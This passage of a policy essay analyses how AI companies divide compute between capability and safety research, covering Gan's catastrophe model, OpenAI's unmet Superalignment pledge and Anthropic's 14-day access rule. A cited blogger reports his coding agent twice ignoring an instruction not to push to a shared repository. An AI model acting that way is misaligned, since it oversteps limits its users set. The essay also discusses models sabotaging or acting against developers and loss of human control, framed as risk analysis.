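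Wehner spent about a week on the question, asks readers to take his conclusions lightly, and warns that they are sensitive to the weights. He also notes that more capable AI systems might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter little. One commenter objected that capability research may lose its feedback advantage once models can do week-long tasks, because testing an improvement on those tasks may take a week, while many safety experiments will stay short. Wehner's model gives no dates, and a score gap of 1.24 can't be converted into months of lead for capability research.

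### Whether companies will change course later

Michael Dickens doubts that companies will switch to safety work once they have human-level AI, as many of their plans assume. He points out that they already employ human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities, and he expects them to do the same with AI researchers. The first company to build human-level AI would probably have a rival only a few months behind, so it would have as much reason as before to stay ahead.

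The companies' best answer is that today's systems are not dangerous enough to justify switching AI labor to safety research, but later ones will be. Dickens would find this more convincing if the companies already put safety first when it conflicted with capability. The race models support his doubt that they will switch later, because a more capable AI also makes winning more valuable. Fudenberg and Koh's result partly supports the companies, since a high enough risk can make restraint stable, but only if company leaders recognize the risk and can see what their rivals are doing.

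One of two further replies to Dickens is that safety may not need a larger share of AI labor, because even a constant share grows with a company's total AI labor, and the systems doing the work will be more capable. But capability research grows just as fast, so safety researchers have less time before AI reaches each new level of capability.

A constant share for safety research is enough only if the field can make good use of the extra labor and wasn't already too small. As a rough calculation, suppose, as Gan does, that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so that ten times the compute makes progress about 3.2 times as fast. If safety progress rises in proportion to its compute, safety researchers get about 3.2 times as much done before each new level of capability. If it also rises with the square root, they get the same amount done as before. If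 extra compute doesn't help because only people can check the results, they get less than a third as much done.

The other reply is that safety research gains more from extra labor than capability research does. Researchers can do some alignment theory with almost no compute, while many ideas for training better models need large and expensive runs. A general solution to alignment might also finish much of the work, whereas companies can go on improving capabilities indefinitely. In Wehner's ratings, alignment theory gets the maximum score of 10 for needing labor more than compute, which supports the point about labor. The main difficulty is that it also gets 1.4 for clear feedback, the lowest of any area, so extra agents could produce a great deal of theory that nobody could evaluate.

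Anthropic's figures probably mean that safety's share of AI-driven compute was already about double its share of overall R&D compute. This is evidence against the prediction that companies will assign AI researchers the way they assign their other resources, but it is weak because about seven-eighths of the AI-driven compute still went to other work.

### Pressures that favor safety

Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, for example, could damage its reputation. Competition leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because its fees don't return the full value of its safety work.

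Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This matters because customers can punish a supplier for frequent mistakes but might not get the chance after a rare catastrophe. The market will therefore fund research on reliability more readily than research on, say, deliberate sabotage by a model that otherwise performs well.

Employees can also press a company to slow down, because it could lose senior researchers who want a slowdown, such as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, if it ignored them. But Rodriguez notes that a company that holds back can also lose its best researchers to rivals with better models. In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The letter shows broad concern in the field, but it doesn't show that companies reassigned any compute.

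Incidents and warning signs have led companies to move resources, at least briefly. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. That costly decision shows that companies sometimes act against commercial pressure. Yet in the workloads OpenAI analyzed in August, most of the chips Astra had stopped using went to other models. According to Rodriguez, safety testers later told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A pause of a few weeks is also easier for a company to accept than a permanent change in how it divides its compute.

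### Whether safety spending helps careless rivals

Some critics of safety research argue that it mainly slows the companies that care about it. Cautious companies adopt each new safeguard, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. Investors then move to the leader, and its better models speed up its research. On this view, safety research without regulation could leave the most careless company in front.

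The argument is somewhat convincing against long pauses, but less so against a modest increase in the safety share. A company that stops for a month today loses about a month. Rodriguez argues that if AI systems were doing all of its rivals' research, the same pause could put it several months of progress behind. If one of Gan's three companies doubled its safety share from 5% to 10% of its compute, taking all the extra compute from capability research, the delay would be much smaller. By his formula, the company would finish the period he models in about 18.6 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33.3% to about 32.3%.

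When one company holds back, its rivals may also slow down rather than speed up. In Gan's main scenario, if one company almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if a common rule held all three companies to the first one's level. If the commercial prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one company would make its rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when a company credibly commits to more safety and less speed (UChicago Harris).

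The critics are also wrong to treat all safety work as a burden on the company that does it. Some safeguards, such as long tests before each release, are a burden, and a careless rival will skip them unless a law requires them. But research can produce a test or training method that costs little to use. Once a company publishes it, even a careless rival may adopt it, especially if it makes the rival's products more reliable.

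## Deciding how much to move to safety, when, and at whose cost

Several people have proposed a share of AI research resources that should go to safety, and their figures are far above the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic measured. Most of these targets rest on judgment or analogy. Gan instead built a model that calculates what extra safety compute would achieve and whether that compute should come from customers or capability research. His answers depend heavily on quantities nobody has measured, but the model shows which of those quantities matter most.

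### The targets people have named

In the 2024 article *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers argued that at least one-third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. They based the fraction on a judgment about priorities, not on a model of risk. Gan cites the article as a forerunner of today's proposals.

The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of a model's ability, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The 25% comes from an analogy with nuclear plants, which by ptd's account often put at least 20–30% of their capital costs into safety; 25% is the midpoint of that range.

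The trigger comes from comparing two disasters. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl, caused about $700 billion in damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, in ptd's view, was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that cost about $3–6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169 on ECI. A rise of 5 ECI points used to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time), and ptd treats it as a doubling of danger. Chernobyl's damage was 117 to 233 times that of the hack, or about seven to eight doublings. Adding 5 points for each doubling gives a trigger between 203 and 208.

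ptd admits that the danger assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it. With the hack's damage at $4.5 billion, the trigger would be about 191 if danger doubled every 3 points and about 242 if it doubled every 10. The nuclear analogy is loose too. Engineers know roughly what a containment building will do, whereas safety compute pays for research that may fail.

A trigger of 205 is also well above current models' scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. By ptd's own rule, models would be more than 70 times as dangerous as Claude Fable 5.2 before the commitment took full effect. ptd concedes that the commitment is too little, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to outperform top human experts at a score of about 210. The proposal is meant to set a precedent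 that companies might accept now and that stricter rules could build on.

Any trigger of this kind needs a score that tracks the danger, and researchers disagree about whether current scores do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete. He writes that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted. If he is right, a trigger based on the ECI could come too early. It could also come too late, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

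Other proposals would go much further. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and customers get 51%, leaving 29% for everything else. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares for both customers and safety research.

These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a company starts with Gan's 50/5/45 split between capability research, safety research and customers, and raises safety to 25% of all its compute. If the extra 20 points come from customers, safety gets a third of R&D compute (25 of 75 points), the share Bengio and his co-authors wanted. If they come from capability research, safety gets 45% of R&D compute (25 of 55).

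### How Gan's model works

Gan models one company during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI systems can automate coding and ends when they outperform top human experts. At full speed, with the 50/5/45 split throughout, the period lasts 18 months. A regulator sets the company's compute split to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at this pace:

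pace = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

Here *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of the AI models doing the research, which rises tenfold over the period. The exponent of ½ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to compute. At this elasticity, halving capability research's share slows progress to 71% of its former pace rather than 50%. If the company kept the halved share throughout, it would finish 4.1 months late. With no growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

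The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, if none has happened yet:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^−*S*

Some danger accumulates with time (*h*), because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers. The rest comes with each step up in capability (*k*), because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. Slower progress therefore increases the first kind of danger but not the second. Both *h* and *k* depend on capability, and three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of capability development.

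Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both kinds of danger. It accumulates, so it continues to protect against later hazards. At the starting safety share of 5%, it grows fast enough to halve the hazard at any given level of capability about every eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

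Gan measures the downside of extra safety compute by the services that customers lose. The value of those services rises with the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality. In the main scenario, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company.

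### An example with ten points of compute

This calculation uses Gan's equations and baseline numbers but is not in his paper. If a company moves ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety for the whole takeoff period, capability research's share falls from 50% to 40% and safety's triples from 5% to 15%. The other 45% is unchanged.

1. Capability research keeps 0.8 of its former share, so at any given date and level of capability it runs at √0.8 = 0.894 of its former pace.
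2. Total compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The research capacity that the company has accumulated by month *T* is therefore proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1. At full speed, this equals 1.83 in month 18.
3. To accumulate the same capacity at 0.894 of the pace, the company needs 2^(*T*/12) − 1 = 1.83/0.894 = 2.04.
4. Solving for *T* gives 12 × log₂(3.04), or about 19.3 months.

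If the company takes the ten points from customers instead, capability research keeps its 50% and the period still ends in month 18. Customers' compute falls from 45% to 35% of the total, a cut of 22%. The last row gives approximate probabilities of catastrophe, calculated by numerically integrating Gan's hazard equation.

| | Full speed | Capability research gives up ten points | Customers give up ten points |
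|---|---|---|---|
| Capability / safety / customers | 50 / 5 / 45 | 40 / 15 / 45 | 50 / 15 / 35 |
| End of takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 19.3 | Month 18 |
| Cut in customers' compute | None | None | 22% |
| Speed of safety learning | 1 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | About 53% | About 57% |

Tripling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by only 37%, because half of the learning doesn't depend on compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Taking the compute from capability research lowers the risk by about four more points, since safety knowledge has longer to build up before each level of capability arrives.

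The delay depends little on how fast compute grows. Gan describes six-month doubling as a fast case, and Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to AI computing capacity double every nine months. With nine-month doubling, the takeoff period in the example would end after 19.5 months.

### Customers or capability research

Slowing capability research also delays benefits to customers, so capability research is not automatically the better source of compute for safety work. Customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, since a company that has finished its capability research can use those chips to serve them.

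Gan compares the two sources at a split of 50/14.8/35.2, where customers have already given up as much for safety as the budget allows. The next table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety. Hazard here is the total over the takeoff period, which is 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| | Customers give up the point | Capability research does, and its chips can later serve customers | Capability research does, and its chips cannot |
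|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Customer services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In this table, taking a point of compute from capability research always removes more hazard than taking it from customers. But customers are the cheaper source if the company can turn its research chips over to them as soon as the takeoff period ends, because each month of delay is then expensive. If it can't, perhaps because it built the chips for training, capability research is cheaper. The extra compute should come from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of the compute after the period ends, and from capability research if they can use less.

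Other assumptions can move the threshold far enough to reverse the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, the extra compute should come from there, however many of its chips customers could use later, because losing one percentage point slows it less. If it starts with less than 42%, the extra compute should come from customers. The extra compute should also come from capability research if the elasticity is below 0.31, and from customers if it is above 0.85. A larger service budget also favors taking compute from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more. Above a budget of about 30%, capability research is the better source even if customers could use all of its chips later.

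Companies' accounts suggest that extra compute for safety should often come from capability research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should slow capability research to free up compute for safety. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the answer to where its safety compute should come from would differ between the two years.

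How Gan values customers' services matters even more. If the value customers get from extra compute falls off faster than a square root, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers. Short-run estimates of demand for language models suggest that it does, but demand might respond more strongly over several years. A regulator would struggle to defend an exact threshold on this evidence.

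When the budget is small, taking it from the wrong source makes little difference. With the 11.5% budget and a good schedule, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, compared with 9 to 16 points with a budget of about 69%. A company that wants a modest increase in safety research can therefore start before deciding where the resources for a large one should come from.

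### What the catastrophe figures depend on

With the 11.5% budget, Gan finds that taking safety compute from customers reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58% if safety's share is constant, and to 51% if the company spends most of the safety compute early. If the initial probability is 25%, early spending reduces it to 14%. In both cases, early spending removes about half of the total hazard.

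Gan takes the starting probabilities as inputs. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25%, Gan's lower case, is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Scaling Gan's result to a 50% starting risk gives a risk of about 30% with early safety spending. Surveys of researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, and the same policy lowers a 10% starting risk to 5%.

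The size of the reduction also depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Under that assumption, early spending leaves a risk of 51%. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50%, early spending leaves 58%. If the pause would cut it to 30%, early spending leaves 43%.

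A target for safety compute could do little good if safety research were much less productive than Gan's baseline assumes, unless the methods also improved. When Gan cuts productivity to a quarter of the baseline and leaves the underlying dangers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9%. Raising safety's share of compute to 14.5% by taking it from customers lowers that probability only to 96.8%.

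Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because AI systems still under control can help align the systems that follow. If the danger continues at full strength, the same safety share leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing policies within the model than for predicting what a given share of compute would achieve.

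### Spending early or waiting

In Gan's baseline, the best schedule that leaves capability research untouched starts by giving safety research more than a third of compute, then lowers that share in steps to 5% by the time the company is halfway to the final capability level. A much simpler schedule does nearly as well, reducing the probability of catastrophe to 52%. It gives safety research 26% of compute until the company is 30% of the way to that level, and 5% after that.

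Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later hazard. Customers also lose less when compute moves to safety early, because models are weaker then and the company has less compute to offer them. Gan proves that in his baseline, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10% a month whenever neither share is constrained by a limit.

Progress in the model starts slowly, so the "early" period lasts longer than it seems to. According to Gan's formula for arrival dates, the company has made 30% of its progress after about 12 of the 18 months and half after about 15. A company that waited until the halfway point to expand safety research would have only about three months to use it, and most of the danger falls in those months.

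The case for waiting is that future AI systems could do more safety research with each chip. A company could then delay most of its spending until it has systems in Carlsmith's "sweet spot", where they are useful but containable. Research on today's models also might not apply to much stronger ones.

Gan considers whether safety research could become productive enough later to justify waiting. Its productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold during the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough. The threefold rise he tests can't make waiting better by itself, but it might if knowledge also loses half its value by the end of the period.

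His baseline is pessimistic about safety research, though. It assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive but don't improve safety research at all. Growth in total compute also speeds up capability research, while safety learning depends only on safety's share of compute. If AI systems do most of the work in both fields, it is hard to see why only capability research would benefit.

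By a rough calculation with Gan's formulas, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would still fall over time if safety research also became ten times as productive. If, in addition, safety research gained as much from growing compute as capability research does, the ratio would rise at first. That would justify saving some of the safety compute for later, but a long wait would still be dangerous because the final stretch is short.

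General progress may not improve safety research as quickly as it improves coding. According to *AI #194* by thezvi, GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that pattern continues, companies that plan to wait will have to start early on training models specifically for safety research or building better tools for it.

People also disagree about how much time is left. Thezvi reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) in 2027, but also advises readers to be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal. If the takeoff starts next year, companies that wait will have almost no time to hire staff and build tests. If it starts much later, companies that move a third of their compute now could spend years studying models they will soon retire. Gan's result does not settle this, because his model covers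 only the period from automated coding onward.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down sharply later. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would wait until AI development passes a defined threshold of risk. Governments would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but they warn that their plan will be impossible without preparation now.

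Early spending is therefore easiest to justify when it pays for preparation. Companies will need tests, monitoring tools and trained reviewers before they can use a large supply of AI labor for safety, and these remain useful if the takeoff period comes late. Early spending is harder to justify for detailed studies of one model's behavior that may not apply to its successors. Waiting also depends on companies switching to safety work later, and Michael Dickens doubts they will.

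### What capability spillover changes

Capability spillover weakens the claim that taking compute from customers neither delays nor speeds anything up. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. That rate is an assumption, and the true one probably varies widely between projects.

In the ten-point example, spillover would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 17.8 if the compute came from customers, and from 19.3 months to 19.0 if it came from capability research.

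The company could cancel the extra speed by shifting 2.5 points of compute from capability research to safety, on top of the ten points taken from customers, for a split of 47.5/17.5/35. Its effective capability research would then equal the amount at full speed, and the period would again end in month 18.

In Gan's model, not knowing about spillover does more harm than not knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator chooses one constant split before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. With the 11.5% budget, in the ten cases without spillover, this split raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best choice the regulator could make if it knew which description was true. With spillover, it can raise it by almost 6 points.

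Most of the loss comes from missed opportunities. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so they miss out on fewer services, and a regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same budget. But Gan's comparison covers only one company. If rivals also used the published results to build stronger models, the regulator could not cancel the extra speed by changing how one company splits its research.

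Gan's proof that safety spending should come early does not cover spillover, so the question of timing also remains open. Early safety research with high spillover would speed up capability from the start and leave less time for safety knowledge to build up. A company that spends early should therefore begin with projects that are unlikely to make models more capable, such as tests for sabotage, and check whether its capability teams start using the results.

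## Commitments and rules a company sets for itself

A company can announce a target for safety research and abandon it the next quarter, when a product launch or a rival's new model makes its chips more valuable for other work. Companies have tried to bind themselves in four ways: reserving compute for safety, restricting what a new model may do in its first days, moving staff and chips out of capability work, and making the next training run wait for evidence of safety. So far, the company that makes such a rule can also change it, so how well the rule binds the company depends largely on whether outsiders would notice a change.

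### A reserved share of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to find ways of controlling AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained.

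In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's regular budget, which executives reassess every quarter. Researchers who need more chips between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of compute at 1–2%.

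OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. In a letter later in 2024, it said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It had earlier given the period as four years. It wrote that the commitment had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that the company was still upholding it.

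It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% in the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of the original compute would equal about 5% of the total after one year and 0.3% after three. If it doubled every nine months, the industry rate that Bogaart and colleagues report, the shares would be about 8% and 1.3%. OpenAI's compute probably grew at a different rate, but any fast growth would shrink the share in the same way.

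If the pledge meant 5% a year, the amount due after one year would be about 1.3–2% of the company's total compute at that point. That is close to the New Yorker's figure, if that figure is a share of current compute. A pledge that sounded like a fifth of the company's compute could therefore be met with a very small share, though this does little to defend OpenAI, since it never told the team that it had chosen this reading.

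A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its pledge would have to settle five terms in advance.

| Term | What OpenAI's wording left open | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whether "secured" included chips on order; the total stayed fixed as the company grew | A share of all R&D compute used in the current quarter |
| Period | Whether most of the compute could come in the fourth year | A minimum for every quarter, with any shortfall repaid in the next |
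| Recipient | Whether one team or every safety project could count toward the total | Projects that meet a published definition of safety research |
| Hardware quality | The age of the chips and their place in the queue | Chip-hours weighted by speed, with the same priority as capability jobs |
| Reporting | How to calculate the share and who would see the result | Quarterly figures that an outside evaluator compares with job records |

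Hardware quality can greatly change how much computing power a given share of chips provides. If a company has 9,000 new chips and 1,000 old ones that run at a quarter of the speed, and gives safety researchers all the old ones, it can truthfully report that they have 10% of its chips. Those chips supply only 2.7% of its processing capacity. Priority also matters, because a safety job that capability teams can interrupt at any time may never finish.

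Choosing the recipient of a pledge is harder. A pledge to one team is easy to check but ends if the company disbands the team, while a pledge to "safety" in general survives a reorganization but lets the company count work it would have done anyway. After Leike, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders, resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. Both are safety work in a broad sense, but the team had been set up to do only the second. Reporting separate totals for research, mixed projects and routine operations, as described earlier, would reveal such a change.

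The executives who set OpenAI's quarterly budget and ruled on requests for extra chips could break the company's pledge. According to Kahn's sources, Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation, and he stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources said access to compute got worse after that, though one said the problems had existed from the start. A reserve gives a team little protection if a powerful executive has to defend it every quarter.

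The shortfall became public only through leaks, after the team no longer existed. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had been signing agreements that let OpenAI take back vested shares from anyone who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would fix it. Quarterly reporting would have exposed the problem by autumn 2023, without anyone having to risk their job or shares.

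The main objection to a fixed reserve is that it can waste compute, because safety researchers might run pointless experiments to use up their allocation while other teams wait for chips. A team of 25 might well have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2023, but the team was limited by the compute it had and was asking for more. AI labor also makes compute easier to use. If 25 researchers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher did in August 2026, they would consume about $175,000 of inference a day, not counting any experiments the agents ran. A company could also let other teams borrow idle chips from the safety reserve, as long as it logs the loans and safety researchers can take the chips back at short notice.

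### Who may use a new model first

A company could reserve plenty of compute for safety researchers and still give its capability teams earlier access to its newest and most capable model. Anthropic announced a rule on this in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

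After training a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, Anthropic must wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period may grow over time and that he wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

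If Anthropic trains a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait covers about 16% of each model's time as the leading model. The wait would cover 29% if new models came every 48 days, which was the gap between Anthropic's public releases of September 22 and November 9, 2026.

The effect on the speed of capability research is smaller than these percentages suggest, because capability teams can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the new model lets them work *r* times as fast as the old one does. Over 14 days they fall behind by the work that the new model would have added, and the resulting delay is:

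delay = 14 × (1 − 1/*r*) days

If the new model makes the teams 20% faster, the delay is about 2.3 days per model. If it makes them twice as fast, the delay is seven days. The delay would approach the full 14 days only if the old model were useless by comparison. The rule is therefore weak while each model is a modest improvement on the last, and gets stronger as models contribute more to building their successors. This suits what Anthropic presents as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable successors), but it makes the present version closer to a trial run.

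How much the rule helps safety research depends on how quickly Anthropic clears a model. If clearance takes four days, safety researchers get the model ten days before the capability teams. If it takes 14 days or more, they get no head start. Faster clearance would lengthen the head start, but it would also mean less testing before agents based on the new model begin work inside the company.

A head start in access also doesn't give safety researchers more chips. Anthropic's capability teams could run the older model on the same chips for two weeks, much as OpenAI's other models used most of the compute it withdrew from Astra in August. The rule would shift AI labor to safety research only if Anthropic gave safety researchers the compute that the new model would otherwise have used for capability research.

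A simple calculation suggests that a short waiting period combined with a transfer of chips could double safety's share of a new model's research. The calculation assumes that the model does the same amount of research every day for 90 days, that Anthropic clears it immediately, and that 12% of its research would normally be for safety, the share Anthropic appears to have measured for AI-driven work in July. If all of its research were for safety in the first 14 days, and the usual 12% after that, safety's share over the 90 days would be about 26%. This is an upper limit, because few companies have two weeks of well-specified safety projects ready for all their agents.

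Anthropic would also have to define when the 14 days begin. Developers train a model in stages and can use unfinished versions along the way. If the period began after the first long stage, much of it could pass before the model was useful for research. If it began at the end of training, capability teams might already have used an earlier version for weeks. The simplest solution would be to bar capability teams from every version of a new model until 14 days after the final version is ready.

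The exemption for safety work needs a boundary too. A new model could write software for safety experiments that also makes the next training run cheaper, or generate examples of good behavior that later become training data. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that use the new model. The developer's own experience is also a reason to worry about written rules, because one of his coding agents twice ignored an all-caps instruction not to push changes to a shared repository.

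Anthropic can use access controls to make the rule much harder to break by accident. It could issue credentials for the new model only to approved safety projects, record every job, and block requests from capability teams. Executives could still override the controls, but doing so would leave a record. Without these controls, any team lead with access could break the rule, perhaps just by misjudging a project's purpose.

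Someone outside the company would then have to see the record. Amodei's September proposal, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, would give embedded evaluators the permanent, employee-like access they need for this. Checking a 14-day rule would be one of their easier tasks, since they would mostly need the model's access log and a sample of the projects. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A narrow right to inspect the log would reveal fewer secrets than general access, so a company should find it easier to grant.

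### Moving people and chips

Moving staff or compute to safety is better evidence of a company's priorities than a promise about the future. Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models. In November, it announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

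Many of these people came from capability teams, so the transfer adds staff to safety work and takes some away from capability research. They also know how the company's training systems work, which helps them choose safety problems and judge what agents produce.

The transfer is much weaker evidence about AI labor, because agents do not automatically follow the employee who used to direct them. If the capability teams keep their compute budgets, each remaining researcher can run more agents, and the amount of AI labor on capabilities may not fall. If the budgets move too, the change could be considerable. At the rates OpenAI reported for August, 100 researchers would use about $60,000 of inference a day at the median and more than $700,000 at the 90th percentile. Anthropic's reported figures cover only people, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

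Not all of the staff went into research. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Claude is speeding up the development of in-house replacements for other companies' software. This work uses AI labor to reduce danger, since a thief who stole a powerful model could run it without safeguards. But much security and monitoring work is mixed or operational under the classification described earlier, and a company could do a great deal of it without learning how to tell what goals a model is pursuing.

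Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which supports him to some extent because six weeks at the new pace brings about as much progress as 12 at the old one.

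Postponing a training run frees a large number of chips, which Anthropic could use to run safety experiments, serve more customers, or run smaller capability experiments that will make the January run more effective. In the last case, part of the delay would be extra preparation. Anthropic measured safety's share of R&D compute for a week in July, and similar measurements before and after the postponement would show where the chips went. Total R&D compute matters too, because safety's share can rise when a large run stops even if safety researchers get no additional compute.

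Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pre-training starts. The best evidence is Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on October 26, which had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to improve protection against theft of its models. The blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Other commitments could usefully carry the same risk. A listed company that reported its safety compute in its financial filings would face a penalty for lying about it, although it could still lower the figure if it disclosed the change.

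Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, although some people had expected investors to punish companies for slowing down. The rise is poor evidence that investors like safety spending, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the prospectus had already revealed the delay.

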